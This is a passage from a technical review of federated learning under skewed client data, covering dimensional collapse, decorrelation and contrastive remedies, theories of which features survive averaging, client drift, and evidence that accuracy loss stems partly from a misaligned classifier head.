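They first standardise each of the $d$ numbers in the representation, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch. The covariance matrix then becomes the correlation matrix $K$, with ones along its diagonal. Its singular values $\lambda_i$ add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is $d$, so their average is exactly 1. It follows that

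$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\lambda_i-1)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i^2-2d+d=\|K\|_F^2-d.$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|K\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The diagonal always contributes $d$, so the right-hand side is the sum of the squared correlations between different features. Reducing those correlations is therefore equivalent to evening out the singular values. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, the singular values are 1.9 and 0.1, and if the correlation is zero, both are 1.

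Each client adds $\beta\|K\|_F^2/d^2$ to its usual loss, and β = 0.1 worked best or nearly best in all the settings tested. A round on CIFAR-10 took 6.9 minutes with the penalty and 6.7 without it, compared with about 12 for FedProx or MOON. The penalty does not directly stop a feature from shrinking, because standardising removes differences in scale, but in the CIFAR-100 experiments at α = 0.01 and 0.05 it kept the smaller singular values of the covariance matrix from falling so fast in both the local and global models.

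Adding FedDecorr to FedAvg raised accuracy on TinyImageNet at every level of skew. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with FedDecorr. In runs with 100 clients, 20 took part in each round.

| Clients | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.0 → 40.3 | 39.3 → 43.9 | 46.9 → 50.0 |
| 30 | 26.2 → 36.5 | 30.9 → 39.0 | 37.2 → 44.4 |
| 100 | 21.5 → 30.6 | 24.7 → 33.9 | 30.2 → 38.7 |

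With 10 clients and identically distributed data, the gain on TinyImageNet was about 2 points. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 73.1%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose much less, from 59.9% to 61.5% at α = 0.05 and from 66.5% to 67.1% at α = 0.1.

### Does collapse cause the loss of accuracy?

Shi and colleagues suggest that collapse may be one of the key reasons why federated learning struggles with skewed data, and some of their results fit this. With 10 clients, FedDecorr helped more on TinyImageNet when the skew was stronger. It also helped wide networks more than narrow ones, which have less unused space to recover. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, ResNet-18, with a 512-dimensional representation, gained 5.0 points, and ResNet-32, with 64 dimensions, gained 1.5.

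Other results fit less well. With 100 clients, FedDecorr's gain was nearly the same at α = 0.05 (9.0 points) as at α = 0.5 (8.4 points), and it depended more on the number of clients than on the skew. Each of 100 clients has only about 1,000 TinyImageNet images, compared with 10,000 when there are 10 clients, so local overfitting is likely. Researchers had used decorrelation to reduce overfitting in ordinary training long before FedDecorr, and it may have the same effect here. The gain with identically distributed data also suggests this, although Shi and colleagues suspect that something other than label skew also causes collapse on TinyImageNet.

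When each client instead held a fixed number of CIFAR-10 classes, FedDecorr added 7.0 points with three classes per client but only 2.0 with two, the case where the derivation predicts a narrower signal. The gain also did not grow steadily with the length of local training. On TinyImageNet at α = 0.05, it was 4.2 points with one pass over the data per round, 5.7 with five and 4.2 with twenty.

The CIFAR-100 results are perhaps the most informative, because Shi and colleagues demonstrated both the collapse and its repair on that dataset. FedAvg's accuracy was 6.6 points lower at α = 0.05 than at α = 0.1. FedDecorr visibly improved the spectrum at α = 0.05 but recovered only 1.7 of those points. Either most of the loss had another cause, or the repair was too weak to remove it. Probe results suggest that part of the damage is in the head.

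Decorrelation can also reduce accuracy. Two older penalties that act on the covariance matrix instead of the correlation matrix, DeCov and Structured-DeCov, lowered FedAvg's accuracy on TinyImageNet at α = 0.05 from 35.0% to 32.9% and 32.0% respectively. Shi and colleagues think that penalising the covariance directly makes training unstable.

An independent comparison found much smaller gains from FedDecorr. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Contrastive Learning for Federated Learning*, trained ResNet-18 for 1,000 rounds with 100 clients, five of them in each round. The table shows how many percentage points FedDecorr added to FedAvg's accuracy:

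| Dataset | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +3.2 | +4.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.9 | +0.9 | +1.7 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| TinyImageNet | +0.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

On CIFAR-10, mitigating dimensional collapse clearly helps under strong skew but not under mild skew, as the collapse explanation predicts. On TinyImageNet at α = 0.05, however, the gain fell from 9.0 points in the original experiment with 100 clients to 0.3. The two experiments used different networks, numbers of rounds and shares of clients taking part, so it is hard to say why. Faster training alone does not explain the drop, because the gain was no larger halfway through the 1,000 rounds. Seo and colleagues conclude that "blind mitigation of dimensional collapse is not necessarily helpful".

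*Decoupled Contrastive Learning for Federated Learning* (Kim, Baek and Chung, 2025) also used 100 clients and tested only mild skew (α = 0.3 and 0.5) and IID data. FedDecorr's best accuracy was 0.1 to 1.2 points below FedAvg's in all six comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Together, the experiments support decorrelation as a remedy for strong skew, though the benefit varies greatly between set-ups. They do not establish that collapse causes most of the lost accuracy.

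### Losses that keep features diverse

Seo and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether diverse features help. They began with supervised contrastive learning, a loss that draws representations of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. To count the directions in use, they computed the effective rank. This divides the singular values by their sum, to give shares $p_k$, and takes

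$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and values of 1.9 and 0.1 give 1.2.

On CIFAR-100, the contrastive loss lowered the effective rank of local models, mainly early in training. It did not cause collapse when a single client held the whole dataset, which suggests that small, skewed local datasets were responsible. Seo and colleagues think the pull between images of the same class became so strong that it also weakened the separation between classes. They then added a penalty on pairs of same-class images whose representations were already very similar, and the effective rank rose. The accuracies at α = 0.05, in per cent, were:

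| Local loss | After 500 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg's usual loss | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| With the contrastive loss | 21.2 | 42.9 |
| With the contrastive loss and the similarity penalty | 43.7 | 54.6 |

The last two rows differ only in the penalty against excessive similarity, so the penalty accounts for the 11.7-point gain in final accuracy. Without it, the contrastive loss reduced the effective rank but still finished 3 points ahead of FedAvg, so effective rank alone does not determine accuracy.

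Kim and colleagues split the contrastive loss into attraction and repulsion terms and weight them separately, because the theory behind the standard loss assumes a very large number of examples from other classes, which a small client lacks. On CIFAR-100, their best version improved on FedAvg by 2.5 points at α = 0.3 and by 3.0 points with IID data. The gain was no larger under skew, so it probably comes more from better training in general than from fixing a problem specific to non-IID data.

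Tian, Ben Issaid and Bennis (2026), in *Semantic-based Distributed Learning for Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, address a different loss of variety. Ordinary classifiers tend to map all images of a class to nearly the same point, even without skew. That is enough to name the class but discards differences between, say, one cat and another, which a later task may need. Their method measures the volume that a set of $m$ representations fills, using the coding rate

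$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{m\epsilon^2}ZZ^{\top}\Big),$$

where the columns of $Z$ are the representations and ε sets the precision. Because of the logarithm, spreading a fixed amount of variation over two directions gives a higher rate than putting it all in one. Training maximises the rate for all classes together minus the average rate within each class. The best solutions keep the classes apart while leaving each class several directions of its own.

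The system that Tian and colleagues analyse has no central server and does not average weights. Instead, neighbouring devices exchange summary statistics of their representations for each class and adjust their representations until the statistics agree, so the devices can use different networks. For non-IID data, the method groups devices into clusters whose combined data are treated as IID. Tian and colleagues prove that the optimal representations are diverse for both IID and non-IID data, but they guarantee convergence only for IID data. The method differs from FedAvg in so many ways that we cannot use good results from it to measure how much collapse harms FedAvg.

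### Local updates that overwrite general features

Local training may also damage features that already work well for all clients. *Federated Learning for Feature Generalization with Convex Constraints* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies this using the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For weight $j$, the ratio is $r_j=g_j^2/\rho_j^2$, where $g_j$ is the average gradient and $\rho_j^2$ is its variance across examples. The ratio is high when most examples would change the weight in the same way, and low when the change depends on which examples happen to be in the dataset.

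An earlier result links this ratio to generalisation. After one small training step on $n$ examples, the expected improvement on new data, as a fraction of the improvement on the training data, is

$$R=1-\frac1n\sum_j W_j\,\frac{1}{r_j+1/n},$$

where the $W_j$ are weighting factors that add up to one. If every weight has a ratio of 0.01, this fraction is 0.91 for a client with 1,000 examples, 0.50 with 100 and only 0.09 with 10. Small clients therefore mostly learn the peculiarities of their own data. The formula assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, however, so it covers overfitting within a client and not the further problem that other clients hold different classes.

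Measuring the ratio over all clients would require them to send much more information. The method, FedCONST, uses the size of a weight in the global model as a substitute, on the conjecture that large weights belong to well-learned features. It then restricts local training in two ways. For each output channel of a layer, the changes to the weights must add up to zero, and the vector of changes must be perpendicular to the global weight vector $w$. If the changes would otherwise be random with variance $\sigma^2$, the second constraint reduces the variance for weight $q$ to

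$$\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac{w_q^2}{\|w\|^2}\Big),$$

so larger weights change less. Both constraints are linear. If every client's update satisfies them, the average update does too, so averaging does not undo the protection.

The paper reports higher accuracy than existing methods, but in a large layer the constraint protects any single weight only slightly. In a channel with 576 weights of equal size, the variance falls by only 0.2%. If one weight is three times as large as the others, its variance falls by 1.5%. The constraint does firmly prevent the whole weight vector from growing along its existing direction. This may counter the tendency in Shi and colleagues' equation for strong directions to become even stronger relative to the others, though FedCONST restricts the weights of individual channels, not the singular values of the backbone.

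### Transformers and other large models

Shi and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Recent work on transformers and other large models describes related but different problems. *ForgeVLA* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, and reports that the representations of different tasks become hard to tell apart when clients' data differ. To counter this, the server keeps an average representation of each task, and a contrastive loss on each client pushes the representations of different tasks apart. These representations can overlap even when they use many directions, so this failure need not involve dimensional collapse.

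In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, giving each client images in a different style. They compared the models just before and after averaging. Averaging scattered the representations within each class and brought different classes closer together, relative to the overall spread, so the added scatter was not a sign of better features.

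*Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity* (2026) attributes the collapse to differences in the size of clients' adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by adding a small adapter to its weight matrices, and the adapter's rank limits how many directions it can change. Clients with less computing power may use rank 8 while others use rank 64. Only the larger adapters then contribute directions beyond the eighth, and averaging over all clients can weaken those directions. The proposed correction, raFLoRA, outperformed the strongest existing method for most mixtures of ranks, but only matched it when 70% of clients used the smallest adapter. Differences in class proportions made the results worse, but unequal adapter ranks alone can cause the collapse.

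## Which features survive averaging

Local models that each use few directions can average to a global model that uses many, provided the clients contribute different features. But averaging also weakens features. If one client in ten learns to respond to fur and the others do not, the averaged weights contain a tenth of that response. The feature may still be strong enough to help classify images, or noise and opposing responses from the other nine clients may mask it. Several theories track individual features through local training and averaging in small, simplified networks. They reach different conclusions about whether differences between clients cause features to be lost, mainly because they assume different kinds of difference.

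### Features that few clients share

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Convergence and Generalization in Federated Learning through Feature Learning Theory*, model an image as two patches. One patch contains the client's signal, a pattern $\mu_k$ multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), and the other contains random noise. Any two clients' signals are either identical or perpendicular. Both labels are equally likely on every client, so this is a form of feature skew. For example, one client might have to recognise dogs by their ears and another by their tails.

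The network has one layer of trainable filters, which are weight vectors that it compares with each patch. Huang and colleagues write each filter as its starting value, plus a multiple of every client's signal, plus a multiple of the noise in every training image. They can then track how quickly FedAvg learns the signals and how quickly it memorises the noise. The result depends on how similar client $k$'s signal is to those of all $K$ clients:

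$$\chi_k=\sum_{k'=1}^{K}\frac{\langle\mu_k,\mu_{k'}\rangle}{\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

All signals are equally strong, so $\chi_k$ is the number of clients, including $k$, that have client $k$'s signal. It is 1 if no other client has the signal and $K$ if they all do.

Averaging divides every client's contribution by $K$. But $\chi_k$ clients contribute the same signal, whereas only one client contributes the noise of any particular image. The signal therefore grows $\chi_k$ times faster, relative to the noise of a single image, than it would in local training. On the other hand, the global model memorises noise from the images of all $K$ clients. These memorised patterns are random and partly cancel on a new image, so their combined effect grows with $\sqrt K$ and not with $K$. Overall, the signal gains a factor of $\chi_k/\sqrt K$ over the noise. The square of this factor appears in the quantity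 that determines how well FedAvg generalises:

$$S_k=\frac{n\,\chi_k^2\,\|\mu\|^4}{K\,\sigma_p^4\,d}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images per client, $\|\mu\|$ the signal strength, $\sigma_p$ the noise strength and $d$ the number of values in a patch. If $S_k$ is large enough, the error on new images from client $k$ is at most $e^{-cS_k}$ for some constant $c$. When all clients have the same signal, $S_k$ equals the value for a single model trained on all $nK$ images.

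For a client that trains alone, the corresponding quantity is $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma_p^4d)$. FedAvg's value is $\chi_k^2/K$ times as large, so averaging is better than local training only if $\chi_k$ exceeds $\sqrt K$. With ten clients, the threshold is about 3.2. If no other client shares a client's signal, FedAvg's value is 0.1 times that of local training, and the client would need ten times as many images to make up the difference. If three clients share the signal, the factor is 0.9, with four it is 1.6, and with all ten it is 10. In this model, FedAvg preserves a rare feature but adds noise from clients whose data lack it.

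The threshold is only approximate, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. Huang and colleagues compare the conditions that guarantee success for FedAvg and for local training, and conclude that FedAvg does worse when $\chi_k=1$. However, the theorem's condition for failure does not contain $\chi_k$, so it does not prove that FedAvg fails wherever $S_k$ is small. In their simulation of the easiest case, with the same signal on all 20 clients, FedAvg was more accurate than local training.

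They also tested real images, using a variant called weighted FedAvg. The server compares the clients' average representations of each class and gives every client its own mixture of models, with more weight on those of similar clients. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Data | Local training | FedAvg | Weighted FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight classes per client | 20.1 | 40.2 | 60.3 |
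| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet split, α = 0.8 | 38.6 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-100, twenty classes per client | 6.6 | 14.0 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet split, α = 0.8 | 7.0 | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Digits in five styles, one per client | 82.0 | 82.7 | 84.7 |

The digits experiment is closest to the theory's setting, because its clients differ in the appearance of their images. Plain FedAvg was less accurate than local training on two of the five digit styles. On photographed house numbers, accuracy was 65.3% with local training, 62.9% with plain FedAvg and 67.8% with weighted FedAvg. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence, because plain FedAvg's accuracy there varied by about 7 points, more than its shortfall against local training in the Dirichlet split. Weighted FedAvg also gives each client a personalised model, which suits that client's mix of classes even if its features are no better.

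### Features that opposing signals cancel

Huang and colleagues compare FedAvg with no averaging. *Provable Benefits of Local Steps in Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (Bao, Crawshaw and Liu, 2024) compares many local steps with single-step averaging, in which clients send an update after every step. Each client again has a feature that determines the label, and both labels are equally common, but the images also contain weaker, opposing patches that point to the wrong label. Bao and colleagues call some of the features confounding. Clients with a confounding feature all have the same set of opposing patches, one for each confounding feature, while a client with a normal feature has opposing patches for that feature only.

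Suppose there are ten clients with one feature each, and five of the features are confounding. The network cubes its response to each patch, so the pull on a weight is proportional to the cube of the patch's strength. Let the true feature pull with strength 1 and each opposing patch with strength 0.199. On the client that needs confounding feature 1, the net pull towards that feature is 1 − 0.199 = 0.801. The other four clients with confounding features each pull against it with 0.199, and the remaining five do not affect it. With single-step averaging, the overall pull is

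$$\frac{1-5\times0.199}{10}=0.0005.$$

Averaging reduces the positive signal to a tenth but only halves the opposing signal, which comes from half of the clients. The net pull is about 1,600 times weaker than in local training. If a normal feature's five opposing patches each have strength 0.1, its net pull falls only tenfold, from 0.5 on its own client to 0.05 after averaging.

Averaging also reduces the contribution of the noise in a particular image by only a factor of ten, so on clients with confounding features the network memorises the noise before it learns the features. Once it has memorised enough to label the training images correctly, the gradients become too small for it to learn anything else. Bao and colleagues prove that single-step averaging ends with zero training error on every client, but that test error is almost zero only on clients with normal features and is close to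 that of random guessing on clients with confounding ones.

In local training, each client's own feature grows fastest. The client soon classifies its images correctly, so its gradients shrink before the opposing patches have much effect. Bao and colleagues prove that every client learns its feature this way, but the proof covers only separate models (ten in this example), without any averaging. Their theorem for an averaged model requires much weaker opposing patches, whose strength falls towards zero as the dimension of the data grows. Under that condition, clients can train to the end and average once, and the resulting model has all the features and classifies well on all clients. Averaging after every local step may also learn the features eventually, but only after many rounds of communication. The paper has no theorem for repeated averaging with strong opposing patches, the case closest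 to ordinary FedAvg.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support a benefit from local steps. Bao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell odd-numbered classes from even-numbered ones. Each of eight clients had equal numbers of both labels, but a different mix of the ten original classes. A parameter $h$ set the degree of difference, from 0 for an IID split to 1. All runs reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the training images. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

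| Local steps per round | Plain images, $h$ = 0.25 | Plain images, $h$ = 0.5 | Augmented images, $h$ = 0.25 | Augmented images, $h$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| 8 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| 16 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| 32 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

The gains are consistent but modest, at about 3 points on plain images and 1 point when random flips and crops enlarged the training set. Bao and colleagues cite earlier work in which local steps raised accuracy on IID data, so the gains may have little to do with heterogeneity.

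In another test, they imitated the opposing patches by subtracting a faint image from another client. Local steps helped more as the subtracted image became stronger, as the theory predicts. However, the subtracted image did not depend on the label of the image it altered, whereas the opposing patches in the theory always point to the wrong label. The result is therefore better evidence that local steps help with noisy data than it is for the cancellation argument.

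### When differences reveal shared features

Clients may also use the same features in different ways. In a theory by Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, this helps FedAvg learn the features. Each client predicts a number from an input $x$ with $d$ values. The correct answer depends on only $k$ features, which are the same for all clients, but each client weights them differently:

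$$y=\langle B_*w_{*,i},\,x\rangle+\text{noise}.$$

The $k$ columns of $B_*$ are the true features and $w_{*,i}$ is the ideal head for client $i$. FedAvg trains one global backbone $B$ and one global head $w$. Collins and colleagues ask whether the columns of $B$ come to span the same space as those of $B_*$.

Take two features, $u$ and $v$, and four clients whose targets are $2u+v$, $2u-v$, $v$ and $-v$. The average target is $u$, because the contributions of $v$ cancel. In single-step averaging, all clients update the backbone using the same global head, so the new backbone depends only on the average target:

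$$B_{t+1}=B_t(I-\eta w_tw_t^{\top})+\eta B_*\bar w_*w_t^{\top},$$

where η is the step size and $\bar w_*$ is the average of the ideal heads. The only new feature that can enter the backbone is $B_*\bar w_*$, which is $u$ in this example. If the clients used some other feature $v'$ in place of $v$, the average target would still be $u$ and training would produce exactly the same weights. Single-step averaging therefore cannot recover the right features in both cases. Collins and colleagues turn this argument into a proof that, for any starting backbone and any number of rounds, there are true features that the method fails to learn.

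A second local step changes the outcome. During the first step, each client's head moves towards its own target, so the client with target $2u-v$ gives $v$ a negative weight. In the second step, the update to the backbone multiplies the target by the head. Both have a minus sign for $v$, and the product is positive. This client therefore strengthens $v$ just as the client with target $2u+v$ does. After averaging, the new contribution to the backbone is approximately

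$$\eta^2B_*\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_{*,i}w_{*,i}^{\top}\Big)B_*^{\top}B_t,$$

for $M$ clients. In the example, the matrix in brackets has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so both features grow.

Under the theorem, if the clients' ideal heads vary in all $k$ directions, two or more local steps make the distance between the learned and true features shrink exponentially with the number of rounds. The upper bound on the number of rounds is proportional to $1/s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the heads in the direction where they vary least. If all clients had the same target, $s^2$ would be zero and the theorem would no longer apply, because only one combination of the features could be learned from the data.

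This result shows that dimensional collapse in local models does not have to carry over to the global model. Each client's target is a single direction, which is about as narrow as a training signal can be, yet the average covers all $k$ features. Shi and colleagues did measure a collapse in global models, but under conditions that the theorem excludes. The theorem assumes a linear network, unlimited data on each client, and a step size that shrinks as the number of local steps grows, which keeps the local backbones from moving far apart. It also assumes that all clients draw their inputs from the same distribution and differ only in the correct answer for a given input. In an ordinary label-skewed split, by contrast, a cat has the same label on every client, so the targets do not cancel when clients pool their data.

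Collins and colleagues confirmed the theory in a simulation with 40 clients, 100 input values and five shared features. FedAvg with two local steps found the true features but did not minimise the average loss over all clients. Single-step averaging reached a stationary point of that loss, where the gradient is zero, but did not find the features and had a larger error than FedAvg after fine-tuning on a new client. A method can therefore do worse on the training objective and still learn better features.

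They also trained convolutional networks on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes, with 80 clients that each had 500 images from 5, 15 or 25 of those classes. FedAvg took 50 local steps per round, and FedAvg and single-step averaging each took 125,000 local steps in total. When new clients fine-tuned the models on the 20 remaining classes or on CIFAR-10, FedAvg was clearly more accurate. With five classes per client, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 also changed the early layers much less in FedAvg's network than in the single-step network, which suggests that the features in FedAvg's early layers already suited the new images.

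In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and α = 0.6, Collins and colleagues measured how similar the representations of different images were. FedAvg gave images similar representations if they belonged to the same class and dissimilar ones otherwise, and this pattern became clearer as the number of local steps rose from 10 to 50. Single-step averaging gave nearly all images dissimilar representations, even within a class. This is surprising because single-step averaging is close to ordinary training on pooled data, which normally groups images by class. The single-step model may have trained poorly, although Collins and colleagues tuned its step size and tried larger batches. Local steps made a much smaller difference in the experiments of Bao and colleagues, where both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly.

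### Missing classes and the starting weights

None of these theories includes label skew. *Initialization Matters* (Jhunjhunwala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adds it to a model much like that of Huang and colleagues. All clients have the same signal but different proportions of the two labels. The parameter $h$ is the share of all examples that belong to the rarer label on their client. It is 1/2 when every client is balanced and 0 when every client has only one label. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a larger $h$ meant greater skew.

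The effect of skew depends on each filter's random starting weights. Some filters start out responding to the signal with the correct sign, and Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call these aligned. Others start with the wrong sign and are misaligned. For aligned filters, neither skew nor the number of local steps $\tau$ affects the guaranteed ratio of learned signal to memorised noise. For misaligned filters, the guarantee is smaller by a factor of

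$$h+\frac{1-h}{\tau}.$$

With ten local steps, this is 0.55 for balanced clients and 0.1 for clients with a single label. With 100 steps, the values fall to 0.505 and 0.01. More local steps therefore make skew more harmful, though Bao and colleagues found the opposite for their kind of heterogeneity.

This happens because the network discards negative responses. A misaligned filter for label +1 responds to the signal only in examples labelled −1. If a client has only −1 examples, training soon corrects the filter's sign, but the filter then stops responding to the signal in that client's examples and so stops learning it. If a client has only +1 examples, the filter never responds to the signal. Both clients keep memorising noise at every step. A client with both labels can correct the filter and then keep strengthening it.

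The theory predicts that pretraining helps most under strong skew, because a pretrained network starts with fewer misaligned filters. Experiments on CIFAR-10 with SqueezeNet, a small image network, fit this prediction. Pretraining raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.3% at α = 0.1, from 75.6% to 79.7% at α = 10, and from 79.6% to 81.7% with pooled data.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also tried to count misaligned filters in ResNet-18. They treated a filter as misaligned if most of its responses had opposite signs at the start and end of training. On CIFAR-10, 25.5% of filters were misaligned when training started from random weights, and 12.6% when it started from pretrained weights. These proportions hardly changed with α, which fits the theory that alignment depends on the starting weights and the signal. But a pretrained network needs to change less in any case, so fewer sign changes do not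 prove that alignment caused the higher accuracy.

### Client drift that cancels out

The theory of client drift, which is older than these theories about features, also predicts too much damage in some cases. It usually measures heterogeneity by how much the clients' gradients differ. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* that this ignores how the clients' movements combine. They propose measuring the average drift at the optimum instead. All clients start from the weights that minimise the overall loss and train for several local steps. The average drift is the size of their average movement, divided by the step size and the number of steps.

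In the earlier example of drift, clients A and B had the losses $3w^2$ and $(w-4)^2$, and the overall optimum was $w=1$. If both clients start there and train to their own minima, A moves by −1 and B by +3, so the average moves by +1. If A's loss were $w^2$ instead, the optimum would be $w=2$, and the clients would move by −2 and +2. Both would still drift, but their average would stay at the optimum.

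Drifts also cancel in a linear model when the clients have different inputs but share the same rule relating inputs to labels. With $M$ clients and $n$ examples each, random label errors make the clients' gradients at the optimum differ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while the average drift is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nM}$. For 100 clients, the average drift is about ten times smaller.

Wang and colleagues found that the average drift stayed close to zero as the number of local steps increased on two datasets that come divided among real users: handwritten characters and posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They also point out that SCAFFOLD, which corrects drift, performs about as well as plain FedAvg on many realistic datasets. But they acknowledge that the pessimistic theory matches results on artificially divided data, including most experiments with Dirichlet splits. In the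 paper's final version, Wang, Das and colleagues (2024) limit the claim to "certain federated datasets".

Their convergence theorem assumes that each client's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Each client's data alone would then determine all the weights. Without this condition, *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) proves that FedAvg has no guaranteed advantage over single-step averaging with larger batches, even if the clients' losses share a minimum. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (Patel and Glasgow, 2024) also proves that the usual bounds on how much clients' gradients differ cannot explain why local steps help.

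*Revisiting Consensus Error* finds that the curvature of the losses is a better explanation. FedAvg has an advantage when the curvature is similar across clients and changes gradually, which fits the one-weight example, where equal curvature made the drifts cancel. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Power of Adaptive Weighted Aggregation in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, also attribute part of the gap between theory and practice to common measures of heterogeneity. All this work concerns how quickly training reaches a low loss, but a low average loss doesn't guarantee good features, as the simulation by Collins and colleagues illustrates.

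### Why the theories disagree

The four theories of feature learning differ in what the clients have in common and in how their data differ:

| Theory | What clients have in common | How clients differ | Effect on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Nothing, unless they have the same signal | The pattern that determines the label | Noise weakens signals that few clients have |
| Bao and colleagues | Opposing patches, on some clients | The pattern that determines the label | Single-step averaging loses some features, and local training learns them |
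| Collins and colleagues | A small set of features | How the features determine the answer | Differences reveal the features if clients take at least two local steps |
| Jhunjhunwala and colleagues | One signal | The proportions of two labels | Misaligned filters learn less, especially with many local steps |

Much of the disagreement arises because the theories make different comparisons. Finding out whether skew harms feature learning requires changing the skew while keeping the algorithm the same. Huang and colleagues do this by varying the number of clients with the same signal, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues do it by varying the balance of labels, and both find that skew is harmful. Bao and colleagues keep the data the same and change the number of local steps, so their results do not show whether FedAvg would learn more from IID clients. Collins and colleagues relate the speed of learning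 to the degree of difference between clients, but they study differences in the task itself.

A Dirichlet split over labels most closely matches the assumptions of Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, because images of a class look alike on all clients and some clients lack some classes. But their theory has only two classes and one signal, so it cannot predict which of many features a client with two classes out of ten would lose. Hospitals with different scanners are closer to the model of Huang and colleagues, except that the signals in real scans would overlap instead of being perpendicular, which raises $\chi_k$ and makes averaging more useful.

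The theories also differ in whether they train the head, the model's output layer. Huang, Bao, Jhunjhunwala and their colleagues all fix it and train only the filters, so any loss of accuracy in their models must come from the features. Collins and colleagues train the head as well. Their global model can have exactly the right features and still predict badly for every client, because one averaged head cannot match all the clients' targets. The model becomes accurate only after a client fine-tunes it.

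## Lost features or a misaligned classifier

Label skew can push the averaged head in the wrong direction even if the backbone has the right features. Let $w_c$ be the head's row of weights for class $c$, $z$ the representation of an image, $y$ its label and $p_c$ the probability that the model gives to class $c$. With the usual classification loss, a training step of size η changes the row to

$$w_c-\eta\,(p_c-\mathbf 1[c=y])\,z,$$

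where $\mathbf 1[c=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. On a client without cats, this term is always 0 for the cat row, so every image pushes the row away from its own representation. Images of different classes usually have some features in common, so the push can also lower the score that real cats receive. Suppose ten clients have the same backbone, and a typical cat gets a cat score of 3 from one client's head and −1 from each of the other nine. The averaged head gives it 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, although the backbone has lost nothing.

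### Circuits, probes, refitted heads and a common dictionary

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports four tests for this kind of damage. The researchers trained global models on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with ten clients, using a small convolutional network (CNN) and a ten-layer ResNet. Training lasted 100 rounds, with five local passes over the data per round. The data were either IID or split with α = 0.5, 0.2 or 0.05. During local training, each client set about 99.9% of its weights to zero, because it is easier to trace how a sparse network reaches its output. The researchers also repeated the tests on dense versions of the CIFAR-10 CNN.

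They first looked for circuits, which are small sets of channels (filter outputs) that are enough to predict a class. They froze the trained network, attached an on/off switch to each of the CNN's 448 channels, and trained the switches to predict the class with as few channels on as possible. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of channels found in both circuits by the number found in at least one, layer by layer. For example, two circuits of 40 channels with 25 in common have an overlap of 0.45.

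On CIFAR-10, the average overlap between clients' circuits for the same class fell from about 0.80 with IID data to 0.45 at α = 0.05. Each client's own circuits changed little from round to round, so the clients had settled on stable but different ways of recognising a class. The overlap between the global model's circuits and the clients' fell from about 0.85 to 0.55. At α = 0.05, the global model classified no cats or deer correctly, but when the researchers switched off everything outside the cat or deer circuit, it labelled every image of that class correctly.

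For the probes, they trained a new head on the frozen backbone with all the training images. In a separate test, they kept the old head and refitted it on only 200 images, 20 from each class. The CIFAR-10 accuracies of the sparse CNN, in per cent, were:

| Data split | Original head | Probe | Head refitted on 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
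| α = 0.2 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 60.9 |
| α = 0.05 | 43.1 | 64.7 | 53.3 |

Between the IID split and α = 0.05, the model's own accuracy fell by 25.2 points, while the probe's fell by only 3.8. Refitting the head at α = 0.05 recovered 10.2 points.

Finally, the researchers compared the features of the IID model and the α = 0.05 model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that encodes each representation as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. The two models had separate encoders and decoders but shared a dictionary of 2,048 concepts, of which 2,021 (98.7%) were active in both. The dictionary can also translate one model's representations into the other's. The IID model's head reached 59.0% accuracy on representations translated from the α = 0.05 model, close to the 64.2% it reached on its own model's reconstructed representations. The α = 0.05 model's head reached only 36.5% on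 representations translated from the IID model.

The researchers conclude that misalignment between the backbone and the head is the root cause of the lost accuracy, though they accept that the backbone also gets worse.

### How far the tests support misalignment

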